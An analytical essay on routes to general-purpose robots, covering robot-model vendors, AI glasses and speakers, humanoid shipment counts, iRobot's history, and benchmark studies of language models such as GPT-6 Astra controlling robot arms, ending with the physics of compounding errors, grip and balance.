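Physical Intelligence, Skild AI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia would rather sell the model, or the computers it runs on, than the robot. A company whose model works in arms, humanoids and wheeled robots can spread the training costs over all of them, and doesn't have to guess which type will succeed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* page calls the product an "intelligence layer to power any kind of robot". Skild similarly advertises one brain for any robot and any task. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2025 that "the age of generalist robotics is here". Nvidia has the safest position, because it gives away its GR00T models and sells the computers that train and run them.

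Customers' access is more limited. When Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, any developer could use the planning model, but only early-access partners got the models that move the robot. Gemini Robotics 2.5 also went to partners. The planning model is evidently ready for anyone to try, but the models that control movement still need Google's supervision. Physical Intelligence has been more open. It published the weights of π0 in February 2025, more than a year before it opened its trial service.

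Skild's videos show its robots doing a wide range of tasks, but the company publishes few measurements. The robots have put earphones into their charging case, straightening the ones that went in crooked, and have loaded a dishwasher and watered plants. The company said the plant-watering required less than an hour of human demonstrations, but it released very little footage. Rivière and Denain judged the earphone robot to be at least three times slower than a person and found no evidence that it could do the same with any other object.

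This route has made more progress in adapting models to different robot bodies than in getting robots to complete tasks reliably. Google DeepMind's smaller model adapts quickly to unfamiliar arms, but the larger one sealed a plastic bag only 40% of the time, according to the Chosun Daily. Physical Intelligence's robots averaged about 52% on a set of household challenges they had trained for specifically. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, told reporters that true dexterity was still far off, and that a person adjusts after one or two mistakes while a robot needs far more.

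Companies that sell robot models are left with smaller customers, because the companies with the most robots, such as Amazon and Tesla, are building their own models. Each of these smaller customers has its own hardware and its own awkward task, which could turn a model company into a consultancy that tunes robots one at a time. Better models would solve this problem, because customers would need little help adapting a model that required five minutes of new data instead of a few days.

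### Devices that see and hear but cannot move

Smart speakers, glasses and pins avoid the hardest part of robotics because their owners do the moving. A company can make them cheaply, connect them to a language model and sell millions. Some executives expect these devices, rather than robots, to bring general AI into everyday life. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that glasses which "see what we see, hear what we hear" would become people's main computers and give them "personal superintelligence".

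So far people have bought AI glasses for simpler uses. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Meta's glasses, sold more than 7 million pairs of AI glasses in 2025. They take photographs, play music, translate and answer questions about what the wearer is looking at, and they still work as ordinary glasses when the AI makes a mistake.

Humane, a company founded by two former Apple employees, tried to sell a general product first, before the model behind it was good enough and with no narrow job to fall back on. It launched the Humane AI Pin in April 2024 for $699 plus $24 a month. The pin clipped onto a jacket, listened, took pictures and projected text onto the wearer's palm with a laser, and it was meant to do much of what people use a phone for. Reviewers found it slow, hot and often wrong. For part of that summer, customers returned more pins than they bought. HP paid $116 million for most of the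 company's assets in February 2025, and the pins stopped working ten days later.

In 2025 OpenAI agreed to pay about $6.5 billion for io, a hardware company co-founded by Jony Ive, the designer of the iPhone. Reports described the first device as small, screenless and aware of its surroundings. In February 2026 OpenAI told a US court that the device would not ship before the end of February 2027.

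Smart speakers provide the longest record of whether a narrow product can become general. Amazon released the Echo in 2014, and by early 2025 it counted about 600 million devices with its assistant, Alexa. Outside developers added tens of thousands of functions, but most people kept using the speakers for music, timers, the weather and lights, and Alexa was still not general after ten years of wide use. In February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, which used large language models to let the same speakers hold a conversation and carry out requests that nobody had programmed. This generality came from models trained on text, while the existing product supplied the microphones and customers.

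### What the humanoids shipped in 2026 are for

Humanoid shipments have grown very quickly. The market researcher Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). The projection of about 82,000 for the whole year is probably too high, because it would require another 44,000 in the last quarter, nearly three times the third-quarter total.

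Estimates of humanoid robot shipments vary. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that, for the first half of the year, Counterpoint counted over 22,000 and Smart Analytics Global 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) cites an IDC count of nearly 25,000, more than five times as many as a year earlier. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives a lower Chinese share, also from IDC data. The two percentages may measure different things, such as where the robots were made and where they were sold. The totals probably also differ partly because some firms may count robots with a humanlike upper body on wheels and others may not.

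The counts are weak evidence of ability. Counterpoint attributes most of the recent growth to robots that serve the public in parks, shops and other venues. A robot that waves, dances and answers questions at a theme park can succeed commercially without picking anything up. Black warns that robots in staged videos are usually either controlled remotely by a person or running a program written for that one routine. In HumanoidMegaHub's summary of the same figures, the share of the largest maker, AgiBot, fell from 43% in the first half to 28.8% in the third quarter as UBTECH rose to third place. The market is becoming more competitive, but it isn't yet a market for general labour.

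### iRobot and the products that stayed narrow

The robot vacuum was the narrow robot with the best chance of becoming general. Brooks, who built the can-collecting robot Herbert, founded iRobot in 1990 with Colin Angle and Helen Greiner. The company launched the Roomba in 2002 and went on to sell tens of millions of home robots worldwide. It also had famous engineers and a head start of several years.

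iRobot also tried repeatedly to widen its range of products. It made the PackBot, which soldiers used to inspect caves and defuse bombs, and the Scooba, which washed floors. It made one robot for cleaning gutters and another for swimming pools. With partners, it built robots that let doctors and managers attend meetings remotely. It announced a lawnmower in 2019 and shelved it the following year. Each of these products needed a new body. One of the most successful additions, a mopping robot, came from a company that iRobot bought in 2012. In 2016 iRobot sold its military business to concentrate on home products, which in practice meant floor cleaners.

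Chinese competitors made vacuums that were cheaper than iRobot's and often better. Amazon agreed to buy iRobot for about $1.7 billion in 2022 but dropped the deal in January 2024 when European regulators objected. In December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy, and Picea, the Chinese company that manufactured its vacuums, took it over.

Price competition and regulators caused much of iRobot's decline, so its bankruptcy proves nothing about general-purpose robots. The twenty years before it are more relevant. The Roomba became much better at vacuuming as it gained the ability to map rooms, avoid cables and empty itself, but none of this brought it closer to clearing a table. Roborock's Saros Z70, a robot vacuum released in 2025, has an arm that can pick up a sock or another object weighing less than 300 grams, though reviewers found that the arm often failed. Roborock had to add that ability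 with new hardware and software, as it would for any other robot.

Unitree is a better case for optimists. According to *The Robots Cometh* (Campbell, 2026), the company began with robot dogs in 2016, moved to humanoids, and in 2026 showed a half-ton machine that carries a pilot and can walk on two legs or four. Its cheap motors and joints, and its experience with balance, were useful at every step. But the company widened its range by building new machines, and the dogs it had already sold did not become more general.

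A few products, such as smartphones and Tesla's cars, have taken on new tasks after they were sold. Tesla owners who bought software for motorways later received updates for city streets. In both cases, the hardware could already do more than its first software allowed. A phone's screen can show anything, and a car that can steer on a motorway can steer in town. A Roomba's hardware could do little besides vacuum, and a robotaxi's can do little besides drive, but a machine with two arms and decent hands can do much more. If any narrow robot on sale today becomes general, it will probably be one of these machines with new software, and the job it was first sold to do may matter very little.

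### Factories first or homes first

Forecasters disagree about the order in which general-purpose robots will reach different settings. Candelon and Asséo (2026), in *The jagged frontier gets a body*, expect robots to move from factories to warehouses, then to commercial spaces such as shops and hospitals, and finally to homes. They think robots already do cleaning and inspection at scale. They expect robots to handle parts on assembly lines within three years, restock shelves and serve customers within five, and provide general-purpose help at home within 10 to 15.

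Both have a stake in the subject. Candelon is a partner at a private equity firm, and Asséo helps to sell AgiBot's robots in Europe and invests in technology companies. People who sell robots usually have a reason to promise them early, so their estimate of 15 years for home robots is more believable than the same estimate from a sceptic. They may also have a reason to tell executives that factories and shops come first, because those are their customers.

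The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026) suggests that the first destination may instead be the home. Part of the case seems to be that workplaces are harder for robots than they appear. Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026), a Russian summary of the magazine's reporting, lists unreliable mechanisms, limited durability and high cost as the reasons humanoids aren't ready to replace workers in large numbers. The first two problems matter less in a home. A robot's hands last ten times as long if it works two hours a day instead of 20, and a dropped towel doesn't stop a production line. Rivière and Denain agree that speed and reliability at each task matter less in homes, but add that range and robustness matter more, since owners don't want to retrain a robot after buying new saucepans.

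A robot costs less per hour in a warehouse than in a home because it works more hours. A $20,000 robot that lasts three years costs about 90 cents an hour if it works 20 hours a day in a warehouse, and about $9 an hour if it works two hours a day in a kitchen. The home can still be the better market, because the alternative there is paying a cleaner $175 a visit or spending an evening on the chores oneself, while warehouses already have purpose-built machines that are faster and reliable. The case for a household robot therefore depends largely on whether it can do enough different chores to fill those two hours.

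The two forecasts may conflict less than they appear to. A robot that folds laundry and makes beds could sell well to households in two or three years without offering general-purpose help, which Candelon and Asséo expect to take 10 to 15 years. So far, 2026 doesn't closely match the order in either forecast, because most of the growth in humanoids came from public venues, Candelon and Asséo's third room.

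Their last date looks cautious given their own evidence. They report that the winning time for 100 metres at Beijing's humanoid games fell from 21.5 seconds to 8.64 in a year, although the winner couldn't stop afterwards and crashed into a barrier. They also write that hands are now starting to improve as fast as legs have. If that is right, a decade seems too long an estimate for a robot that can load any dishwasher. It would be about right if hands remain harder than legs.

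## General-purpose language models that control robots

Companies that start with a robot product hope it will become general later. The opposite approach is to take a model that is already fairly general, because it learned from text, images and code, and have it control a machine. Until 2026, this seemed to work only for planning, and only some of the time.

### From SayCan to Butter-Bench

Google's SayCan (2022) was one of the first systems of this kind. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, explains that a language model could split the job of cleaning up a spill into steps such as getting a rag and driving to the spill, and would know that a placemat makes a poor rag. But it couldn't tell which steps the robot could manage from where it stood. SayCan therefore gave each skill $k$ that the robot had already learned a score,

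$$\text{score}(k) = P(k \text{ is useful} \mid l)\; P(k \text{ succeeds} \mid s),$$

where $l$ is the instruction and $s$ the current situation. The language model supplied the first factor, and a value function trained on robot experience supplied the second. Suppose "pick up the rag" gets 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.05 for success, because the rag is in another room. Its score is 0.03. "Go to the cupboard" gets 0.3 and 0.9, which makes 0.27, so the robot goes to the cupboard first.

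Each skill had its own policy, and the robot could do nothing outside its list of skills. Williams describes this lower level, producing the movements, as the bigger bottleneck. RT-2 got around this bottleneck a year later, but only by further training a vision-language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations, which turned it into a robot model.

Language models also struggled with planning. In Butter-Bench, which the company Andon Labs published in October 2025, they steered a robot vacuum around an office with simple commands such as driving to a point or taking a picture. They had to help someone who had asked for the butter, which meant finding the delivery, working out which bag held the butter and waiting until the person had taken it. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people steering the same robot averaged 95%. The vacuum needed no dexterity, so poor manipulation can't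 explain the gap.

### What the model gets to command

A language model can control a robot at many levels, from setting the force in each motor to giving instructions to a trained policy. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026), a study for Anthropic, compares these action interfaces, mostly in simulation.

| Action interface | What the model supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|
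| Joint control | A command for every joint at every step | Claude Opus 4.6 kept a four-legged robot balanced but couldn't stand it up |
| Gripper movements | The next shift and turn of an arm's gripper | 0 to 5.5% of kitchen tasks completed |
| Controller code | A Python program that reads the sensors and drives the joints | The best models balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds |
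| Training a policy | The reward, the practice environment and the network | GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the best walking policies in four hours |
| Steering a walking policy | Speed and direction | Best score of 54 out of 100 over 11 navigation tasks |
| Supervising a VLA | A decision to accept, edit or replace each proposed movement | Far better than direct control, but worse than the VLA alone on familiar tasks |

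Newer models did better overall. On a combined score for nearly the whole suite, Claude Opus 4 got 0.115 and Mythos Preview got 0.389. But no model ever got a fallen humanoid to stand up.

At the lowest level, joint control, the models were 200 to 400 times too slow to balance a legged robot in real time. Balancing takes about 83 commands a second, and the models produced 0.2 to 0.4, even without reasoning first. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator while the model generated each command, so their joint-control results show what the models could do if speed didn't matter.

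Speed matters less for an arm bolted to a table, yet the models still nearly always failed at tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. Much of their difficulty was in locating objects. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32% when the researchers gave it a cursor that it could place on the camera image to identify an object and read its distance. A compass also helped the walking robots, while depth maps made little difference for either the arm or the walking robots. On a real four-legged robot with a crosshair drawn over its camera image, Opus 4.6 reasoned that a small bin was out of the way because it was to the left of the crosshair, but the robot walked into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres.

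Language models were useful as supervisors of a VLA mainly on tasks the VLA couldn't handle by itself. On the 40 tasks it knew, the VLA did better alone than with any of the language models supervising it. Mythos Preview did worse on these than two older Claude models because it overrode the VLA's good suggestions too often. But on three new tasks that the VLA could never complete alone, Mythos Preview solved a significant share.

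### GPT-6 Astra takes the top place

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and advertised its skill at operating computers and at 3D modelling. Within days, people were connecting the model to cheap robot arms. A member of OpenAI's robotics staff had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, and the fifth attempt was strikingly good.

Videos like that are weak evidence of how often a robot fails. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) systematically tested Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a pair of arms. At every turn, Astra received three camera images, the positions of both grippers and a written record of the attempt so far, but no depth readings or object coordinates. It replied with a target position, angle or opening for either gripper. Software with no learned parts calculated the joint movements, and the next turn's input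 included how far the gripper had ended up from its target. Astra had up to 100 turns per attempt and 50 attempts per task.

It succeeded in 22.48% of the 2,100 attempts, more than any of the 40 robot policies with public results. The best of those, DM0.5, averaged 19.34%. Two other language models used the same interface, but OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.88% of attempts and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.92%, so the interface alone can't explain the result.

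The ranking calls for some caution because Astra received a description of each task and how the benchmark scores it, and nobody reran the robot policies with that text. The average scores also don't show how little the two kinds of model overlap in the tasks they do well on.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best robot policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
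| Solve an equation with blocks or tiles | 40% | 0% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |
| Complete a set of four in mahjong | 0% | 90% |

Astra did well when the hard part of a task was deciding what to do, but badly when it was the movement. For instance, it could choose the right mahjong tile but never finished the play. It also knocked over the blocks already in a tower while reaching for the next one.

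Zhang and colleagues also interfered with eight pick-up tasks that Astra could normally do. It still succeeded in all eight with the camera images upside down, in four when the directions of movement were reversed, and in three when a random error averaging 10 cm was added to every movement. In one of the reversed runs, it noted that its estimate of forward and back had been reversed. Eight attempts per condition is a very small sample, and no robot policy was given the same test. But Astra made these corrections within a single attempt, without retraining, which meets much of the working definition of an agent.

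### The same benchmark at 22% and at 82%

Other teams soon tested Astra on RoboDojo too. Zhou, Hou and colleagues gave it a different set of tools in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026). The Galbot Team, from a Chinese robot company, compared direct control with supervision of a robot model in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). The Joint Research Team's *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), published on the Chinese AI company SenseTime's SenseNova website, tested Astra under the most generous conditions.

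| Test | Conditions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Direct control, all 42 tasks | 22.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Direct control with other tools | 26.9% |
| Galbot Team | Direct control, ten selected tasks | 26% |
| Galbot Team | Astra reviews π0.5's movements, same ten tasks | 48% |
| Joint Research Team | Notes from demonstrations, up to ten times the steps | 81.9% |

The model's weights were the same throughout, so the difference between 22% and 82% comes from the help it got.

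In the Galbot Team's version, the VLA π0.5 proposed a sequence of movements, and Astra either let the first part run or replaced it with a short correction. π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the steps the robot carried out. Based on its published results, π0.5 alone would have succeeded about 16% of the time on these tasks, so the two models complemented each other. The team had chosen mostly tasks on which π0.5 performed poorly, which left a lot of room for improvement.

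π0.5's suggestions didn't always help Astra. On ten tasks from RoboLab, another simulated benchmark, Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts alone and 46 with the suggestions. These were mostly simple pick-and-place tasks for one arm, and π0.5, which had no training data for them, succeeded in 18 attempts alone. The two together did better than either alone at hanging up a mug with robot hands instead of grippers. They scored 82 out of 100, compared with 62 for π0.5 and 4 for Astra.

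The Joint Research Team also let Astra study the benchmark's training demonstrations before the test and write itself a package of notes, reference movements and reusable code. They found that the notes helped much less on tasks that were less like the demonstrations. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that a single demonstration lowered Astra's success on matched tasks, from 22.9% to 17.9% with images and to 12.9% as text. One example from another layout may lead a model to copy positions that no longer apply, whereas a whole training set lets it work out what stays the same.

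The team also allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps, which roughly tripled success on RoboDojo. The reason is simple arithmetic. If each try succeeded with probability $p$ and a failed try did no harm, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries would be

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

With $p$ at 0.27, roughly the robot's success rate at the normal limit, ten independent tries would give a 96% chance of at least one success. The measured figure was lower because a failed try can make the next one harder, for example by knocking a block out of reach. With both kinds of help, Astra came close to a perfect score on several other simulations. These included the kitchen-task family on which Anthropic's models had scored at most 5.5%, though Astra was tested on newer and partly harder versions.

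All of this is easier in simulation than in a real kitchen. A simulated gripper can bump into the table a dozen times without breaking anything. The simulation can also pause between decisions, so a model can think for half a minute about a falling glass that would otherwise reach the floor in under half a second. The Joint Research Team built a prototype benchmark in which time continues while the model thinks, and Astra's observations were sometimes out of date before it started moving. Astra also lost track of things it had changed itself, such as a refrigerator it had left open.

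### Real arms and a simulated humanoid

Astra performed much worse on real robots. Zhou and colleagues found that it reliably did basic pick-and-place without demonstrations, but it succeeded in only 40% of attempts overall and failed some tasks every time. Zhang and colleagues stopped their hardware trials early because Astra kept commanding unreasonable movements, some of which damaged equipment. The Joint Research Team tried eight kinds of robot and found that Astra was good at picking things up from a table but poor at handling cloth, making precise contact and completing long tasks. Extra steps were no longer an easy way to raise the score, because each one takes time, adds wear to the arm and risks a collision.

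The clearest measure of progress on hardware is Ember-0, a test by the robot infrastructure company XDOF in which a real pair of robot arms attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts in September 2026, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 41.2% in November, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). With 480 attempts per model, the gain is too large to be explained by chance. The success rate for picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%. The new model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, a task that models had failed in all 143 earlier attempts. Both tasks involve soft materials, which the autumn reports had listed among Astra's weaknesses.

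Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) covers a wider range of skills in simulation. Each model wrote code to control a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. It practised each of ten tasks five times, kept only its notes and programs, and was then tested on each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

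Half of those 61 successes came from three tasks that it did perfectly: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could also walk to a goal without disturbing a package. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, all the models together got five dishes into the rack, and none put any laundry into the washing machine. These failures reflect the limits of what the models can work out in five practice sessions with a simulated pair of hands, rather than the limits of robots, since robots with trained policies already fold laundry for paying customers.

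### Seconds and dollars

The Galbot Team had Astra plan a humanoid's motion over an obstacle course. Thirty seconds of movement took 250 calls to the model at an average of 39.86 seconds each, or 2 hours and 46 minutes in total, with the physics simulation paused during each call. None of the five attempts reached the end of the course. Delays matter less for robot arms, because a cup on a table stays where it is while the model plans. On Ember-0, the average delay before each batch of movements fell from 15 seconds with Astra to 10.1 seconds with its successor. That is quick progress, but both are still far slower than π0.5, which takes tens of milliseconds.

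Developers can address the slowness of language models by using faster models or by having another system handle fast control. The Joint Research Team found that Astra could direct a humanoid while a high-speed controller kept it balanced. A language model can also do its reasoning in advance. In a side experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Astra wrote and refined a program that played a simulated piano with two robot hands, sending 45 joint commands every twentieth of a second. While such a program runs, the model's slowness no longer matters, but the robot also can't draw on the model's judgement.

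*Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) tested Astra on tasks that require remembering earlier events, such as counting or keeping track of a hidden object. Astra chose the positions the gripper moved between and succeeded in 737 of 800 episodes (92.1%), compared with 60.8% for the best trained policy on the leaderboard. An episode took 9.5 calls on average and cost $0.39.

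At the other extreme, the Galbot Team's 50 direct attempts at RoboDojo used 1.13 billion tokens. Nearly all tokens in this kind of work are cheap repeated input, and the Joint Research Team's rule of thumb is a dollar per million tokens. At that rate, each attempt cost about $23 and each success about $87. When π0.5 supplied most of the movements, each success cost about $26.

The difference probably comes mainly from how far the robot moves per call. The Galbot Team's direct controller called Astra for a new decision every one to five control steps, while the gripper in the memory tasks could travel a long way on one instruction. An engineer can therefore cut the cost a great deal by calling the model less often, as long as nothing unexpected happens between calls.

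Nvidia's tests give a different ordering. *具身智能，变天了* (定焦One, 2026), a Chinese business article, reports that Astra succeeded 66.3% of the time in a pick-and-place test when it controlled the arm itself, at a cost of $1.96 per success. When Astra planned and a robot model moved the arm, each success cost $17.72. Even at the lower cost, a packing robot that handles several hundred items an hour could never pay for itself.

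### Where the skill came from

These results count fairly heavily against the claim that physical skill has to come first. Brooks expected reasoning to be the easy part once a machine could sense and move. OpenAI's models developed in the opposite order. GPT-5.5 could already write software and reason about difficult problems when it was close to useless with a gripper, and the physical skill came one generation later. That order holds no matter what Astra trained on.

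The stronger conclusion, that physical skill can emerge from text, images and code alone, depends on the training data, most of which is secret. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European law requires, lists text, images, audio and more than a million hours of video. It also lists private data sets from unnamed third parties, covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts", and data that OpenAI and its suppliers created for a wide variety of tasks. The summary doesn't mention robot data, and its box for other kinds of data is empty. This doesn't rule out robot data, because a robot recording can be stored as video plus a text file of numbers.

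A more specific claim has circulated since November. According to 定焦One, between September 2025 and August or September 2026 OpenAI bought about 10 million hours of embodied data, around 70% of the supply on the American market. Embodied data here means recordings of robots and of people working with their hands. The article attributes the figure to a recent report by the investment bank Nomura, but gives no title or link and doesn't explain how Nomura knows. It also says, without citing a source, that Astra's robot skill comes from these data.

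The figure of 10 million hours is suspicious. *野村谈人形机器人* (赵颖, 2026) summarises a Nomura report of 5 July in which the key figure is also 10 million hours, but as the amount of data the whole industry would need per year if it shipped 100,000 humanoids. The summary does not mention OpenAI. Somebody may have confused the two figures, or a later Nomura report may contain a purchase figure that happens to be the same.

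The purchase isn't implausible, though. First-person recordings cost 100 to 300 yuan an hour in July, by Nomura's estimate, so 10 million hours would cost roughly $140 million to $450 million, which OpenAI could afford. OpenAI also announced a robotics team in June. But 10 million hours is about 20 times what Generalist used for GEN-1, and 定焦One itself estimates that the industry has only millions of hours of cleaned, usable data. Some of the purchases would also have come too late for Astra, whose newest data dates from 6 August.

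If the report is true, Astra would be less surprising, because it would be a very large language model that had also been trained on more data about human and robot movement than any robot company's model. It would still be evidence for the reverse route, because OpenAI could buy that data without selling any robots. But it would no longer show that a model can gain physical skill as a by-product of learning to write code and draw 3D objects. If the report is false, it remains possible that this happened, which would be remarkable.

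### Who will make the robot's brain

People in robotics disagree about whether general-purpose models will work for robots, and their views tend to match their commercial interests. Wang Xingxing founded Unitree, which makes robot bodies and would gain if anyone could rent a good model to control them. He has said that OpenAI's next generation, GPT-7, might fully solve embodied AI in 2027, and more cautiously that a breakthrough is one to three years away. Investors seem to agree, since Unitree's shares rose by more than 70% in the last two weeks of October. Wang Qian, who runs the robot-model developer 自变量机器人, thinks general-purpose models are unlikely to extend to robots. He argues that they can't run at a reasonable speed on a robot, so robots need a model built for them.

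Researchers with less at stake are also divided. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams it was "totally possible" for one large model to be very good at both reasoning and action. The memory tasks give this view some support, because Astra did better when it commanded the gripper itself than a separate system that used Astra as its planner and had a reported score of 79.1%. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, replied in effect that Astra is too slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is far too big to run on board a robot, which needs something local for when the internet connection drops.

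Most of the autumn's results favour a division of work in which the general model plans the task and checks the result, while a robot model makes the movements. This nearly doubled success in the Galbot Team's RoboDojo comparison. But Anthropic's tests and the RoboLab result show that it helps only when the robot model is good at the movement and the language model doesn't intervene unnecessarily. The division may not last, because the robot model's share of the work will keep shrinking if the general model gets better at movement every two months.

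The case for specialists is strongest in tasks that depend on contact, such as inserting, screwing and handling things with fingers. Zhou and colleagues built a set of simulated tasks with very simple goals that require exact alignment and combined turning and sliding, and Astra succeeded in 11.1%. Some of this is hard to judge by sight because it depends on touch. Even so, the knot and the T-shirt are reasons not to name particular tasks that general models will never do. I think speed is a stronger argument for specialists, because a model that needs ten seconds per decision can't catch a slipping glass, even if it knows how.

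The disagreement may also be partly about terminology. Roboticists can already use Astra to build practice environments and produce training data, as Williams expects them to. A small, fast network trained on a general model's successful attempts would be a specialist that learned its movements from the general model. The robot would get its reactions from the small network and its range from the general model, and companies that now make money from robot data would have a new competitor.

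### Every robot with an internet connection

*Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) looks at how quickly this ability could spread. Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, compares robots with other tools that language models have learned to use, such as calculators, web search and whole computers. At present, putting intelligence into a robot is slow and deliberate, because engineers have to adapt a model to each type of machine and usually run it on board. A language model in the cloud isn't tuned to any one robot, so the owner would only need a software update that passes sensor readings to the model and its commands back to the motors. A car might be as easy to control as a factory arm, and people have already had Astra drive a car around a parking lot.

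Isola says that these robots are still far worse than purpose-built ones. He lists slow responses and poor reliability as limits, though he suspects that engineers can overcome them. The advantage he sees is breadth, because robot companies usually improve one machine at a time, while an improvement to the language model would reach every connected machine on the same day.

If Isola is right, a narrow product could become general without a deployment loop or a robot foundation model, as long as its hardware allowed it.

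That favours robots that already have arms, cameras and open software, such as research arms, Unitree's humanoids and household machines like NEO. The argument is weaker for most industrial robots, because many of them have no camera and their owners have good reasons not to connect them to the internet.

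## What makes physical work hard for any model

A general-purpose model that can be connected to any robot still has to act through that robot's hands, and its surroundings keep changing while it computes. The difficulties below affect both language models and specialised robot policies.

### How small errors add up

Clearing up after dinner might take 20 steps, such as opening the dishwasher, picking up a plate and fitting it into the rack. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and one failure spoils the job, a robot finishes $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, of its attempts. To finish 90%, it would need to get each step right 99.5% of the time.

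This calculation leaves out recovery. If a step succeeds with probability $p$, and the robot notices and repairs a fraction $r$ of its failures, the chance of finishing $n$ steps is

$$\big[\,p + (1-p)\,r\,\big]^n .$$

The table applies this to the 20-step job and to the 100 mistakes a day that Rachman and colleagues calculate for a robot making 10,000 movements with a 99% success rate.

| Failures the robot repairs | 20-step jobs finished | Mistakes left per day |
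|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 100 |
| Half | 60% | 50 |
| 80% | 82% | 20 |
| 90% | 90% | 10 |

Recovering from nine failures out of ten helps a robot as much as making each step ten times less likely to fail. It may also be easier, because the robot only has to see, for example, that a plate is lying on the floor of the dishwasher and pick it up again.

The formula assumes that steps fail independently, so it overestimates how well policies that learned from demonstrations will do, because one error makes the next more likely. A common response, which *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) examines, is to have the policy commit to more movements at a time. The policy then makes fewer decisions that could go wrong, but it reacts later when something goes wrong.

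Models have trouble learning to recover from mistakes because most training data shows people succeeding. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), which describes the winning entry in a contest of household tasks, lists this among the main obstacles, since the episodes ran to thousands of time steps and the demonstrations included no recoveries. Memory was another obstacle. A robot holding a radio at the start of a task looks just like one holding it at the end, so a policy that uses only the current observation can't determine whether the task is finished.

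Collecting real failures can be expensive or dangerous. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes using a world model to alter successful demonstrations into plausible failures, each paired with a correction. Other researchers try to limit the effects of a failure while the robot works. In *ReEnvision*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that replanning everything after a slip can introduce errors into movements that were still fine. Their system changes only the movements the slip affects, and averaged 82.8% on five real tasks.

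Companies can also have people correct the robots' mistakes. One customer of Physical Intelligence reports that each new model has packed orders more reliably, with "less fatigue for our remote intervention team", but it still has that team.

### Mistakes with no undo

A robot can recover from some mistakes, such as dropping a towel, but not from others, such as breaking a glass. Suppose each step of a 20-step job has a 0.2% chance of breaking something. About 4% of jobs will then involve a breakage, however good the robot is at recovery, and a robot that does two such jobs a day will break something about every two weeks. Retrying can make this worse because each attempt is another chance to knock something over.

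Software agents can do permanent damage too, but programmers can usually let them practise on a copy of the files. A robot that practises with real plates needs someone to put the plates back, and each attempt happens in real time. A million 30-second attempts would take one robot almost a year of continuous work. A thousand robots could finish in under nine hours, if a company could afford the robots, the plates and the people to reset them.

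Simulation removes both limits, since a program can restore the plate and run thousands of copies at once. The difficulty is that contact is very sensitive to details the simulator may have wrong. To hold a plate of mass $m$ upright between two fingers, the robot must squeeze with a force $N$ that satisfies

$$2\mu N \ge mg,$$

where $\mu$ measures the friction between finger and plate and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A half-kilogram plate weighs 4.9 newtons. If $\mu$ is 0.5 in the simulator, 4.9 newtons of squeeze is enough, and a policy might learn to use 6 to be safe. In a real kitchen the plate is wet, $\mu$ is perhaps 0.25, and the robot needs 9.8. The policy has misjudged one number by half and dropped the plate.

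Training with many different values of the friction coefficient $\mu$ helps, but a policy that can't sense friction then has to grip every plate hard enough to hold the slipperiest one, and a grip that tight could break something fragile, such as an egg. Varying the numbers also doesn't help when the simulator's equations are too simple, as they often are for cloth, food and dishwater. Better simulators and some practice on real objects should narrow the gap between simulation and reality. A robot that could feel a plate starting to slip wouldn't need such an accurate simulator.

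### Deadlines set by physics

A humanoid that stands stiffly falls like an upright pole. If its weight is concentrated at height $h$ and it starts from rest at a small lean $\theta_0$, then after time $t$ the lean is

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\!\big(t\sqrt{g/h}\big).$$

With $h$ at 0.9 metres, a lean of one degree grows to about 14 degrees in one second. Better reasoning does not slow the fall, and language models take several seconds to make a single decision. But balance needs little knowledge of the world, so a small, fast network such as Figure's System 0 can handle it.

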